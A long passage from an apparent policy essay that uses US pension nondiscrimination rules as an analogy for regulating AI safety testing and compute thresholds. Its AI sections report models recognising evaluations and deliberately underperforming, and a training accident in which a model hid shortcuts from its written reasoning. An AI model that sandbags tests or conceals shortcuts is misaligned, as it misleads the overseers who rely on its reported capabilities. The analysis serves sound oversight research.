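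Dean and Larsen list four remaining weaknesses. Executives may lie, employees may conspire without their leaders' knowledge, and a company may do capabilities work on outside computers or put it in the wrong category. They worry most about the last two, because neither requires an explicit lie, and they recommend that each report state that the company has done neither. The basic version of the plan is, in their view, too weak to verify a slowdown, because a real cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure. If this means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using the 15% the cap allows might really be using 21%, or two-fifths more.

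A company could also comply by increasing its total compute. Suppose it has 100 units and uses 20 for capabilities work. Adding 34 units brings the share just under 15% without reducing capabilities work. The new units could serve free users or sit idle, since idle chips count toward the total in the authors' example. Adding them is like hiring the students in the pension plan, which changed the owner's result by enlarging the group. Buying a third more chips costs far more than hiring two students, but AI companies are expanding anyway. Capping the amount of capabilities compute, rather than its share, would avoid the problem.

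Random checks can make false classification riskier for companies. Under the plan, each company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a fraction *q* of the compute reported outside that category is mislabelled, the chance that the sample includes none of it is roughly (1 − *q*)³⁰. That chance is about 4% if 10% of the compute is mislabelled, and about 55% if 2% is. A company could therefore hide a little capabilities work for a few weeks, but probably not a lot, provided the descriptions are detailed enough for a reader to recognise it under another name.

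## Deciding when and under what conditions to measure

A workforce changes during the year, so the same retirement plan can have one coverage ratio in March and another in December. Since 1993 the IRS has let employers run the coverage test using data from a single day, which saves them from tracking everyone who came and went.

Suppose a plan covers all of a firm's highly compensated employees and its 30 rank-and-file office workers, but not its 30 warehouse workers. The ratio is 50%, which falls short of the required 70%. In June the firm lays off 20 of the warehouse workers, which raises the ratio to 75%. An employer free to choose the test day would test in December and ignore 20 people who had worked there for half the year. The IRS therefore requires employers to test on a day that reasonably represents the whole year. If nothing significant changes, the employer can reuse the result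 for the next two years.

### This year's average or last year's

Since 1997 employers have been able to base the 401(k) contribution limit for highly compensated employees, including owners, on the rank-and-file employees' average contribution rate for either the current year or the previous one. Using the previous year's average is more convenient because the owner knows the limit in January. With the current year's average, the firm may not know the limit until after December and may have to refund some of the owner's contributions.

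Both methods are reasonable, but an employer that could switch freely between them would have a large advantage. This invented firm's rank-and-file average was 3% in the year before the table starts.

| Year | Rank-and-file average | Limit using this year's average | Limit using last year's average | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 8% | 5% | 8% |
| 2 | 3% | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 6% | 8% | 5% | 8% |
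| 4 | 3% | 5% | 8% | 8% |

Either method, used consistently, gives an average limit of 6.5%. Switching methods every year gives 8%, as if the staff had saved 6% of their pay throughout, because each high-saving year counts twice and the low-saving years are ignored. An employer could create this pattern deliberately by matching employees' savings generously every other year.

The Treasury's rules let an employer move to this year's average at any time. To move back, it must generally have used this year's average for the previous five years, or for the plan's whole life if that is shorter. An employer can still time a single switch to its advantage, but it can't alternate between the two averages from year to year.

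### A plan that ends when the owner retires

Some plans pass every yearly test because of contributions that the employer will never make. Suppose a firm contributes 5% of pay for anyone under 45, 10% from 45 to 54, and 20% from 55 until 65. The owner starts the plan at 55, retires at 65 and closes it. Over those ten years, the owner receives 200% of a year's pay, the full amount that the schedule offers someone who joins at 55. A clerk who was 30 at the start receives 5% a year, or 50% in total. If the plan had continued and the clerk had stayed until 65, the clerk would have received 375%.

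Defined benefit plans allowed a more extreme version. Orszag and Stein describe a plan in which each employee earns a fixed pension in equal yearly amounts until age 65. A 55-year-old lawyer earns a tenth of her pension each year, while her 25-year-old secretary earns a fortieth of his. If the plan closes when the lawyer turns 65, she has all of her pension and he has a quarter of his. Another formula gave employees a pension of 3% of pay for each of their first nine years and a further 73% for the tenth. An owner who stayed ten years would retire on full pay, but an employee who left after nine would have earned a pension of only 27% of pay.

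The 1993 regulations curbed both designs. Under one of their safe harbours, everyone earns their pension over at least 25 years, so the lawyer would earn 40% of hers in ten years instead of all of it.

An older, more general Treasury rule against short-lived plans requires an employer to intend its plan to be permanent, although it may reserve the right to end it. If the employer abandons the plan within a few years for any reason other than business necessity, the IRS can treat this as evidence that it was never a genuine plan for employees in general. One example in the regulations is an employer that abandons a plan soon after fully funding the pensions of its favoured employees.

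That description fits the retiring owner well, except that the plan lasted ten years. An IRS examiner would have to argue that ten years counts as "a few" and that the owner had planned the closure from the start. Many small businesses close when the owner retires, so the closure alone is weak evidence of such a plan.

Orszag and Stein suggested requiring the employer to make up contributions for younger staff if the plan ends early. This would avoid the argument about what the owner intended. In the invented firm, the employer might have to raise the clerk's rate to the full schedule's average of about 10.7% a year. For a clerk on $40,000, that would cost roughly $23,000. The owner could still close the plan, but would no longer profit from leaving the later years unpaid.

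A make-up rule requires the firm to pay just as it is closing, when it may have no money, so the law would need either an exemption for insolvent firms or a fund that employers pay into earlier. The rule would also have to cover clerks who left before the closure, or owners would have a reason to push them out.

### How much a model may spend on a test

An AI developer tests a model under one set of conditions and then sells it to people who may use it under others. The best-measured of these conditions is test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task. Evaluators usually cap it by limiting how many tokens the model can read and write.

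In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied what happens when evaluators raise the cap for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. AISI estimated each model's 80% time horizon on its cybersecurity tasks. This is the length of task that the model has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

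| | Limit of 2.5 million tokens | Limit of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The current frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

If a company's safety framework called for extra safeguards at eight hours, the best models would be well below the threshold with the smaller limit and well above it with the larger one, without anyone altering the models or falsifying a result.

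A low token cap distorts the result because it cuts off the longest and most worrying tasks first. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. In one simulated network attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

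Newer models also make better use of a large token budget. AISI estimated that over the past year, frontier models' time horizon on these tasks grew about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps the old cap for consistency will therefore understate each generation's capabilities by more than the last.

A model can also spend extra compute on repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the model has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. Repeated attempts matter a great deal for hacking, where an attacker can usually tell which one worked, and less for tasks where nobody can recognise the right answer. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

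AISI's solution is to report how the score changes as the budget grows and, for the hardest tasks, to keep raising the budget until the model stops completing new ones. This is sound but expensive, and AISI does not yet know whether results from small budgets can predict results from large ones. A developer that would rather not find a dangerous ability therefore has an easy excuse to stop early. The budget should depend on what a determined misuser could spend while the model is on the market, which may be more than the evaluation team can spend today, particularly as tokens get cheaper.

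### Tools, effort and versions

A model's score also depends on its tools and on elicitation, the evaluators' effort to draw out its abilities. A model can do things with a code interpreter, a search engine and well-designed instructions that it cannot do in a plain chat window. Some models also refuse dangerous questions that they could answer, so a low score on a weapons test may reflect refusals that a determined user might get around.

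Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* recommends comparing models at similar stages of development, using the same prompting techniques for each, repeating runs with varied prompts, and checking whether a low score comes from refusal or deliberate underperformance. These precautions are especially important when a developer argues that a new model is safe because it scores below an older one already on the market. A team that spent three months trying to raise the old model's scores and three days on the new one could get that result even if the new model were more capable.

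Developers have similar freedom in choosing which version to test. A developer might test an early version, continue training for another month, and release the result under the same name. It might also release the tested version and later add memory or new tools. In April 2025, Meta entered a conversation-tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. That version came second, while the version Meta released to the public came 32nd.

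### Why long tasks are hard to measure

METR's original time horizons came from tasks that mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Like MMLU, such a set stops being useful once models complete nearly all of it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. METR defines the horizon by a 50% success rate, so its figures are not comparable with AISI's.

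Writing longer tasks only partly solves the problem. Finding out how long each one takes requires paying skilled people to spend days on it. A forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, adds that most work taking people 16 hours or more is not fully self-contained. An engineer on a week-long project asks colleagues questions and changes the goal halfway through, so a test that removes all this does not measure the ability to carry out such a project.

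Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. People have to decide whether a research idea is good, which is slower and leaves more room for disagreement than having a computer check whether a program works. A developer that wanted a low score could give such tasks more weight than coding.

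The uncertainty affects thresholds more than trends. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But the horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis took into account people's failed attempts at the tasks, which METR had left out when estimating how long each task takes. A reported horizon of ten hours would become roughly 13 to 15, which hardly matters for forecasting progress but would move a model past a 12-hour threshold.

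### Choosing which runs to report

Even under fixed conditions, a model's score varies from run to run. Suppose a model averages 52% on a test of dangerous knowledge, with a standard deviation of three points between runs, and must score below 50% to avoid extra safeguards. If the scores are normally distributed, a single run has about a 25% chance of falling below 50%. A developer that makes ten runs has about a 95% chance of getting at least one such result, which it could truthfully publish.

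Developers have done something similar with leaderboards, where they want high scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and disclose only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. This evidence is about marketing, not safety tests, but a developer near a capability threshold would have at least as strong a reason to choose which results to disclose.

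The simplest remedy is for developers to register each run before it starts and publish all the results, including those from abandoned runs. Otherwise, readers who see only the best of ten runs may not know the other nine exist. Companies will sometimes have good reasons to withhold details, but they can still tell readers that something is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

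### Models that recognise tests

Unlike the employees in a pension test, AI models can change the result by realising that they are being tested. Test tasks are often tidier than real work, or contain a temptation that seems too convenient, and capable models can notice these clues. A model may then behave more carefully than it would with a customer, or perform below its ability. Developers take this problem seriously. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of biological, chemical and similar risks.

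Training can also spoil a measurement without the model being aware of it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

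This was a single accident, not a controlled experiment, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. The penalty rewarded the model for leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning, just as the coverage test rewards an employer for enrolling its cheapest staff. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Safety tests need the same protection, because once a developer trains a model against a particular test, it needs a different one to find out whether the model has improved.

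### Testing again after release

Repeated testing would fix many of the problems that arise as time passes. Each time, evaluators could test the version then in use, with the tools that customers have since built and the larger budgets that cheaper tokens allow. If they chose the dates themselves and gave little notice, a developer could not prepare a special version or wait for a favourable moment, as the firm with the warehouse could.

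A pension plan can reuse a coverage result for two more years, but that would be far too long for AI. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's tasks double about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold in a year. Most of that growth comes from new models, so a fixed calendar is less useful than a rule that requires a new test after any significant change to the model, its tools or its budget. The developer should compare each update with the last version that went through full testing. If it compares each update only with the one before, twenty small changes can add up to a significant one without triggering a new test.

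Testing more often does not help if every test has the same fault. An evaluator who caps every run at 2.5 million tokens will underestimate the model each time, and a model that detects a test in March will probably detect it again in September. Records of the model's behaviour with real customers are a better check on the detection problem because they do not depend on a staged task.

Retesting is also useful only if the developer can still act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model within hours. Once it has published the model's weights (the numerical parameters that anyone can download and run), it cannot take them back. Tests done before weights are released therefore have to allow for the tools and budgets people are likely to have years later.

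## Required minimums and rules about purpose

Pension regulators never found a measure, a headcount or a test date that planners could not work around, so they added two protections that do not depend on the test result. A required minimum gives rank-and-file employees some contribution. A purpose rule lets an authority consider what an arrangement is for, even if it passes the test. Minimums have been in place since 1982, but the most ambitious purpose rule the IRS proposed lasted eleven weeks.

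### The 3% minimum

In a top-heavy defined contribution plan, where key employees hold more than 60% of the money, the employer must generally contribute at least 3% of pay for everyone else, so the six workers in the eight-person firm got 3%. Orszag and Stein show that without the minimum, the firm could have cut their contributions to 2.6%. The plan would still pass, because the 25-year-old's projected balance at that rate is as large, relative to pay, as the 50-year-old owner's at 20%. The minimum was worth a combined $657 a year to the six workers.

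Planners can avoid a minimum that applies only above a threshold by keeping the plan below it, and a bill then before Congress would have made this easy. It would have stopped counting an owner's relatives as key employees unless they were officers or owners themselves. If the firm's two owners were married, one could transfer her shares to the other and keep her salary. The remaining owner's account would hold less than half of the plan's money, so the plan would no longer be top-heavy. Both spouses could still receive $30,000, while the workers' total would fall from $4,950 to $4,293.

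The 401(k) safe harbours let an employer make minimum contributions instead of taking a test that compares the average savings of highly paid and rank-and-file employees. The Treasury's 2004 rules, published on GovInfo, explain that employers have this choice because employees' savings vary a great deal and highly paid people are more likely to save. Under one design, the employer gives each eligible rank-and-file employee 3% of pay, whether or not that person saves. The owner can then save up to the legal dollar cap even if nobody else saves.

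A clerk on $30,000 who cannot afford to save gets $900 a year from this design and might get nothing under the averages test. However, the owner loses the incentive to care whether the staff save, which was the best feature of that test. The employer also gives up some control, because a safe harbour gives employees an immediate permanent right to matching contributions, as Lowell (2017) points out in *Proposed Tax Bill Would Change the Face of Executive Compensation* and earlier posts on his pension blog. A company that passes the ordinary test easily, and uses its plan to retain staff, would gain little by choosing a safe harbour. The employers most likely to pay the minimum are those that would otherwise fail the test, and these are roughly the employers where the minimum does the most good.

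### The 2001 gateway

By 2000, 3% had become the usual rate for workers in new comparability plans. The IRS responded with a higher minimum, the gateway, which has applied since 2002. Under the IRS's *Nondiscrimination Requirements for Certain Defined Contribution Retirement Plans* (2001), an employer that wants to cross-test such a plan must first give every rank-and-file member at least

gateway = the smaller of (5% of pay) and (one third of the highest allocation rate of any highly compensated employee)

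| Highest rate for an owner | Gateway for staff | Owner's rate ÷ gateway |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2% | 3 |
| 9% | 3% | 3 |
| 12% | 4% | 3 |
| 15% | 5% | 3 |
| 20% | 5% | 4 |
| 25% | 5% | 5 |

Once an owner's rate reaches 15%, the gateway lets the owner take more without giving the staff more. The one-third rule would have restrained the most lopsided plans the most, but those plans can use the 5% alternative instead.

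The eight-person firm is one of them. A third of the owners' 20% is 6.7%, so the firm needs to pay only 5%. The workers' contributions rise from $4,950 to $8,250, and the owners' share of the money falls from 92% to 88%. With the one-third rule alone, the workers would receive $11,000 and the owners' share would be 85%. Even with the gateway, the firm spends $1,500 less than it would on an equal 15% for everyone, and each owner gets $7,500 more.

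The gateway also makes the cross-test easier to pass. A worker who gets a contribution of 5% of pay needs to be only 17 years younger than an owner who gets 20% to match the owner's projected pension rate, compared with 23.3 years younger if the worker gets 3%. The firm can therefore pass with an older workforce.

In its October 2000 proposal, the IRS said that the gateway would constrain the plans with the greatest disparity and leave many others unchanged. The IRS also tried to block the obvious ways around the gateway. For example, employers' matching contributions do not count towards it, so an employer cannot meet it with money that only savers receive.

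The definition of pay was another weak point, and several commenters asked for a looser one. The final rules allow some flexibility in the one-third calculation, because the employer compares the two groups on the same basis. The 5% calculation involves no comparison, so the IRS required employers to use total pay. Otherwise an employer could lower the minimum by choosing a narrower definition of pay. For a clerk with a $30,000 salary and $10,000 of overtime, 5% of total pay is $2,000, but 5% of salary is $1,500.

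Employers might also have avoided the gateway by combining a new comparability plan with a token defined benefit plan and testing the two together, so the IRS gave combined plans their own gateway. Under the proposal, the minimum for staff rose by one percentage point for every five points by which the best-paid group's top rate exceeded 25%. An owner receiving the equivalent of 60% of pay would have had to give the staff 12%. The final version caps the minimum at 7.5%.

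The gateway left some gaps. It protects only employees who get something from the plan, so only the coverage test protects those the employer leaves out entirely. An employer may also test its youngest and newest staff as a separate plan, and can then cross-test the rest without giving that group the gateway minimum. The IRS noted that owners who save through a 401(k) plan may need a lower rate from the employer, which lowers the minimum for staff. An owner who wants 20% of pay could take 12% from the firm and save the other 8%, which would cut the staff's minimum from 5% to 4%.

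Plans whose rates rise gradually with age do not need to meet the gateway, since their younger members can expect the higher rates later. The proposal defined "gradually" to mean that each age band's rate could be no more than five points above the previous band's rate and no more than double it. Without such limits, the IRS explained, an employer could keep rates nearly flat for years and then raise them sharply at about the owner's age. A schedule of 5%, 10% and 20% breaks the five-point limit at the last step, but it meets the gateway because even the youngest employees get 5%.

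### A minimum instead of the tests

Some critics wanted a minimum to replace the tests. For anyone unwilling to abolish the tests outright, Zelinsky suggested a simple requirement, such as a yearly contribution of at least 3% of pay for every member of a defined contribution plan. Orszag and Stein agreed, somewhat reluctantly, that a minimum might work better than the existing rules. They doubted that Congress would enforce equal percentages and expected consultants to find a way around any new test.

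They wanted a minimum employer contribution of 5% to 10% of pay, and would have let employees, including the owners, save up to a fixed multiple of what the employer contributed for everyone. With a multiple of three, an employer that contributed 5% of pay would let each employee save up to another 15%.

In the eight-person firm, this could produce the same amounts as the gateway. Each owner would get 5% from the firm and could save 15%, for a total of $30,000, and the workers would get $8,250 from the firm. But if the owners wanted to put away 28% of pay, they would have to raise everyone's contribution to 7%, whereas the gateway would stay at 5%. (Separate dollar caps might stop them sooner.) Every worker would also have the right to save at the same rate as the owners, and the result would not depend on anyone's age or on an assumed return.

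A New York State Bar committee had already proposed something similar in 1989, and two senators had introduced a version in 1997 with an employer contribution of 1% that employees could match two to one.

The main objection to any higher minimum is that small employers will close their plans, which would hurt the people the minimum was supposed to help. The American Society of Pension Actuaries supported this with a survey covering 10,000 new comparability plans, which found that half of the small firms with such plans would drop them if they had to test on contributions. Orszag and Stein found this unconvincing because the survey relied on actuaries' guesses about what their clients would do, and it asked about a complete end to new comparability, although the proposed rules would only have restricted it. The other half of the firms would have kept a plan, perhaps with better contributions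 for the staff.

Employers also argued that ordinary workers would rather have 5% more in wages. Orszag and Stein accepted that this was often true, but cited research suggesting that workers value retirement saving more when their employer explains it. Their multiple would give owners some reason to explain it. I find the wage objection harder to dismiss than they did, because a clerk who understands pensions well may still need the money this month.

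### Reading the tests by their purpose

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination requirements of section 401(a)(4)* (2004) also requires the tests to be read "in a reasonable manner consistent with the purpose of preventing discrimination" in favour of highly compensated employees. Yet it states that "intent is irrelevant" and that a plan passes if it complies with the rules in form and operation.

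These provisions are compatible if the relevant purpose is the regulation's, not the employer's. When a term has two plausible meanings and one would let an owner take most of the money, the IRS can insist on the other. But it cannot fail a plan that clearly meets the numerical requirements just because the owner wanted to pass as cheaply as possible. This rule poses little risk to the eight-person firm, since the regulations expressly allow cross-testing.

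The BenefitsLink forum thread *catch all anti abuse reg for adp testing* (austin3515, 2015) quotes a provision of the 401(k) rules aimed more directly at what employers do. It bars employers from using changes in testing procedures or plan terms to "inflate inappropriately" the rank-and-file average, or from manipulating the test in other ways, so it also covers tricks the Treasury has not anticipated.

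The word "inappropriately" is hard to apply because the test is meant to make owners raise that average. An owner who matches employees' savings so that she can save more herself is doing what Congress wanted, unlike one who puts $500 into the account of somebody who worked for a week. Most people would agree about both cases, but the Treasury still wrote an exact limit for the $500 trick. An authority that knows about a particular abuse seems to prefer a numerical limit even when it could use a rule about purpose.

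### The proposal that lasted eleven weeks

In January 2016 the IRS tried to make purpose part of the general test. Under that test, a rate group with a ratio far below 70% can still pass without reflecting any business reason. *Nondiscrimination Relief for Closed Defined Benefit Pension Plans* (2016) explained that the original rule allowed this because an employer cannot always predict who will end up in a rate group. That reason does not apply when an employer writes a special formula for people it has picked. Some companies were doing this to give selected executives extra pensions inside the tax-favoured system that would otherwise have had to come from plans outside it.

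The IRS proposed to allow the lower ratio only if the highly compensated employee's formula also applied to a group the employer had chosen by a reasonable business criterion. Any other group, such as one defined by a list of names, would need the full 70%.

In one of the proposal's examples, with a salary added, a firm has one highly compensated employee, who earns $150,000, and five others. That employee and two colleagues, all identified by name, get $20,000 or 10% of pay, whichever is larger. The other three get 10%. The highly paid employee's rate is 13.3%, and the two named colleagues have higher rates because they earn less. The rate group therefore contains two of the five rank-and-file employees, a ratio of 40%. The existing threshold for this workforce is about 28%, so the plan passes if it also passes the test of averages, but it would have failed under the proposal.

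The eight-person firm might have failed too because of the rule about business reasons, if the IRS had decided that a group consisting of the two owners was effectively a list of names. The older owner's rate group would then have needed five of the six workers instead of three. The cheapest fix would have been to raise contributions to 8.8% of pay for the 45-year-old and 13.3% for the 50-year-old. That would have cost the firm more than the gateway did, bringing the workers' total to about $12,300 and the owners' share down to 83%.

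Pension professionals understood this quickly. An article on Mondaq predicted that most new comparability plans would need substantial restructuring and significantly higher contributions. It added that plans putting each employee in a separate group, as many did, could not meet the requirement at all. The industry lobbied the Treasury, the IRS and congressional staff, and organised petitions and letters. ASPPA objected that the proposal would set aside an objective test in place for more than two decades.

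On April 14, two weeks before the deadline for public comments, the IRS announced that it would withdraw this part of the proposal. *Withdrawal of Proposed Nondiscrimination Rules* (2016) said only that the IRS had thought again about the effects on employers' willingness to adopt and keep plans of various designs, and that the issues needed "further consideration". The IRS kept the rest of the proposal, which mostly relaxed the tests for older pension plans.

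Lowell, writing from the practitioners' side, agreed that the IRS was responding to serious abuses. But he fairly objected that nobody could know what an official would later consider reasonable, so a consultant might design a plan in good faith and learn afterwards that it had failed. He had also written in 2013, however, that an expert tester can nearly always get a company's plans through the existing tests, including some that obviously favoured the highly paid. The certainty practitioners were defending was therefore largely certainty that their plans would pass.

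He also thought that most of his colleagues' aggressive designs would have met the new requirement. If he was right, the proposal would have caused a lot of worry but caught mainly the planners who had carelessly used names.

### Certainty and resistance to design

Legal scholars call this a choice between rules and standards. A rule such as a speed limit fixes in advance what is allowed, while a standard such as "drive safely" leaves that to be decided afterwards. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) compares the effort each requires. A rule takes more effort to write, because somebody has to work out the right answer beforehand, but a standard takes more effort each time a person has to predict what it requires or an official has to apply it. Rules therefore suit behaviour that is common and fairly uniform, and standards suit behaviour that is rare and varied.

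David Weisbach's *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) argues that tax planners make simple rules complicated. A rule that gives the wrong answer in a rare case does little harm while the case stays rare, but tax planners look for such cases and sell transactions that fit them, so the cases become common. Legislators add another rule for each one, and the simple rule ends up more complicated than a standard would have been. Weisbach argues that a broad rule against abuse can keep the specific rules simpler, because legislators no longer have to write them to cover every trick.

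New comparability fits this account well. Before cross-testing, very few employers had any reason to give a 50-year-old owner 20% of pay and a 50-year-old worker 3%. Afterwards, consultants openly sold plans designed this way. Fixes to the rules since then have added the gateway, a separate gateway for combined plans, exceptions for gradual schedules and two definitions of pay.

Kaplow's point about frequency favours rules for pensions, because many thousands of small employers need to know each year whether their plan passes, and most cannot afford a legal argument about it. The same point favours standards much more for AI, where a few companies release the most capable models and each model is very expensive to train, so a regulator could review every model individually. But those companies are far richer than any pension consultant and can lobby hard over a single decision. The IRS gave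 up within weeks even though its opponents were mostly small firms and their advisers.

### Minimum safeguards for AI

A minimum in AI law would be a safeguard that a developer must have however harmless its model looks in tests. The state laws already set a few mild minimums by requiring anyone above the compute threshold to publish basic information and report serious incidents. Stronger candidates include protecting the model's weights from theft, filtering the most dangerous requests, and keeping the ability to withdraw the model quickly. These safeguards are most valuable when a test is wrong. A model that hides its skill at designing pathogens may pass the test, but the filter will still block some requests for help designing them.

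Required minimums should apply separately to each danger, just as every employee must receive the gateway minimum. An average of 80% would not show that a developer blocks 99% of dangerous requests about chemical weapons but only 61% of those about biological weapons.

The IRS faced this problem in 2016, when it proposed letting employers with combined plans meet their minimum partly on average. Suppose the minimum is 7.5%, and a firm gives 3% of pay to each of nine employees and 50% to a tenth employee, who earned almost nothing. The average is 7.7%, which is above the minimum. To prevent this, the IRS proposed to count most rates above 15% as 15%, a cap that would be unnecessary if the minimum applied to each person. In this example, the cap would reduce the average to 4.2%.

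A percentage also needs a fixed base. If the law required developers to spend 5% of their compute on safety testing, they would have the same reason to define "compute" narrowly that employers had with pay. A requirement to run particular tests, with a stated budget for each, would be harder to shrink.

The usual objection is that minimums burden developers whose models pose no danger. *The role of compute thresholds* offers a partial answer, because only very expensive training runs reach a high compute threshold, so small companies and university researchers escape the burden. But a compute threshold makes the minimum depend on a trigger, as the top-heavy rules do, and efficient training has already brought some frontier models below 10²⁶ operations. The sensible compromise is to apply light duties, such as reporting incidents, at a much lower threshold than demanding ones.

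Developers may also treat the minimum as all they need to do. The eight-person firm gave all of its workers exactly 3%, and the gateway would give it no reason to pay more than 5%. Orszag and Stein's multiple is a better model. A law might cap the compute a company uses to make models more capable at, say, three times what it uses for safety research. At the example company in Dean and Larsen's proposal, capabilities work took 66% of compute, over sixteen times the 4% that went to all other research, safety included. Companies would still argue about which projects count as safety, but they could do more capabilities work only by also doing more of something useful.

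### Safeguards that rise with capability

Company frameworks generally add safeguards as a model becomes more capable. The more safeguards they add at once, the more a developer can save by keeping a model's score just below the threshold. Suppose a full set of safeguards costs $40 million a year, and a developer must adopt all of them once its model scores 180 on a capability index. Getting a model that deserves 181 to score 179 saves $40 million a year. If the safeguards are instead added in eight equal steps, one for every five points from 165 to 200, the same change in score saves $5 million a year.

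The drawback is that the trick now works at eight scores instead of one, and the law has to specify what happens at each. That seems acceptable, because a developer will take fewer risks for $5 million than for $40 million, and an evaluator's honest error of a point or two does less damage.

The gateway minimum stops rising once an owner's rate reaches 15%, so it has no further effect on the plans that favour owners most. An AI schedule that stopped rising at the level of today's best models would have the same fault within months. A schedule that stays flat over a long range and then jumps is also a danger, as the IRS's limits on age-based rates suggest, because it gives developers nearly the same incentive as a single threshold.

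The IRS also suggested letting an employer with combined plans skip the minimum if the plans passed the test at an assumed return of 6%, instead of the usual 7.5% to 8.5%. This approach would transfer well to AI. A developer could skip a safeguard only by passing a harsher version of the test, with a far larger token budget and with the model's refusals removed. Developers whose models are harmless could then avoid safeguards they do not need, while those relying on a favourable test condition would have to add them.

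### Looking past the number in Europe

The EU AI Act is the closest thing in AI law to a purpose rule, because it lets an authority decide that a model above the compute threshold does not pose a systemic risk, or that a model below it does. Under Article 52, a developer whose model meets the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. If the developer contests the presumption that its model poses a systemic risk, the Commission rejects any argument the developer has not substantiated.

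The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. Six months after a designation, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider.

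Designation reduces the incentive to stay just below the threshold. A developer may still face the full set of duties if its model was trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations or got most of its capability from a stronger teacher model. The three American states have no equivalent, so a model below 10²⁶ operations is outside their definition however capable it is. Courts might fill part of the gap. *The role of compute thresholds* suggests that in a lawsuit, the amount of compute could be evidence of whether a developer should have foreseen the harm. A court that uses compute this way can still hold a developer responsible for a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

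Rebuttal is riskier, because the developer supplies most of the evidence that its own model is weak. Anything that lowers a test score would help the developer's case, such as a small token budget or a half-hearted attempt to draw out the model's abilities. Placing the burden of proof on the developer reduces this risk, but the Commission should also require the harsher version of the tests before it accepts a rebuttal.

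Designation is open to Lowell's complaint about the word "reasonable". A company may spend hundreds of millions on a model, keep below the published threshold, and then learn that an official has decided to regulate it anyway. Officials may also be inconsistent, or give in to political pressure to spare a domestic company or punish a foreign one. Published criteria, written reasons and a right to ask for a ruling before training starts would reduce these problems. The stakes are also lower than in pension law, because designation adds duties from then on, whereas a pension plan that fails its tests can lose its tax relief.

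It also helps to give the regulator this power from the beginning. When the IRS proposed its rule in 2016, employers had been designing plans around the lower ratio for more than twenty years, and they all had something to lose. A state that gave its regulator a power of designation now would disrupt far fewer existing plans than one that waited until developers had planned their training around the 10²⁶ threshold.

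## Audits, penalties and moving the line

Losing its tax relief is a drastic penalty for a retirement plan. The fund has to pay tax on its investment income, the employer loses its immediate deduction, and employees can owe income tax on money they cannot yet withdraw. The IRS rarely goes this far, partly because the penalty would fall on ordinary employees as well as owners, although Congress has exempted ordinary employees from this income tax if the plan's only fault is poor coverage. Usually the employer moves some money instead so that the plan passes the fairness test.

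### Correcting a failed plan

Suppose a firm's rank-and-file employees save an average of 4% of pay in its 401(k) plan. The fairness test then limits the highly compensated group to an average of 6%. The owner is the only member of that group, and she has saved 8% of her $200,000 salary. The firm can refund $4,000 of her savings, or it can raise her limit to 8% by contributing 2% of pay to the staff's accounts. With 20 employees on $40,000 each, that contribution would cost $16,000. Most owners would take the refund, which is taxed as income and gives the staff nothing.

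She does have a reason to hurry. If the firm sends the refund more than two and a half months after the year ends, it generally owes a 10% tax on the refund, here $400. After twelve months, the firm has to use an IRS correction programme. One standard method under that programme is to refund the $4,000 and contribute another $4,000 for the rank and file.

When a plan fails the tests on the employer's own contributions, the firm generally has to add money for the staff. If its plan runs on the calendar year, it has until mid-October to amend the plan retroactively. But the firm still chooses which workers get the money. The eight-person firm that failed after replacing a 25-year-old with a 45-year-old could pass by contributing another $1,500 for the new worker, and the 60-year-old would stay on 3%. The regulations do stop a firm from counting a contribution for somebody who has already left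 without a permanent right to the money, because that person would get nothing from it.

An employer that discovers an older mistake can often fix it without telling the IRS, or pay a fee to have the IRS approve the correction. If an examiner finds the mistake first, the employer negotiates a payment. The IRS began these correction programmes in the early 1990s, and in 2022 Congress made it easier for employers to correct their own mistakes.

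### A penalty nobody wants to use

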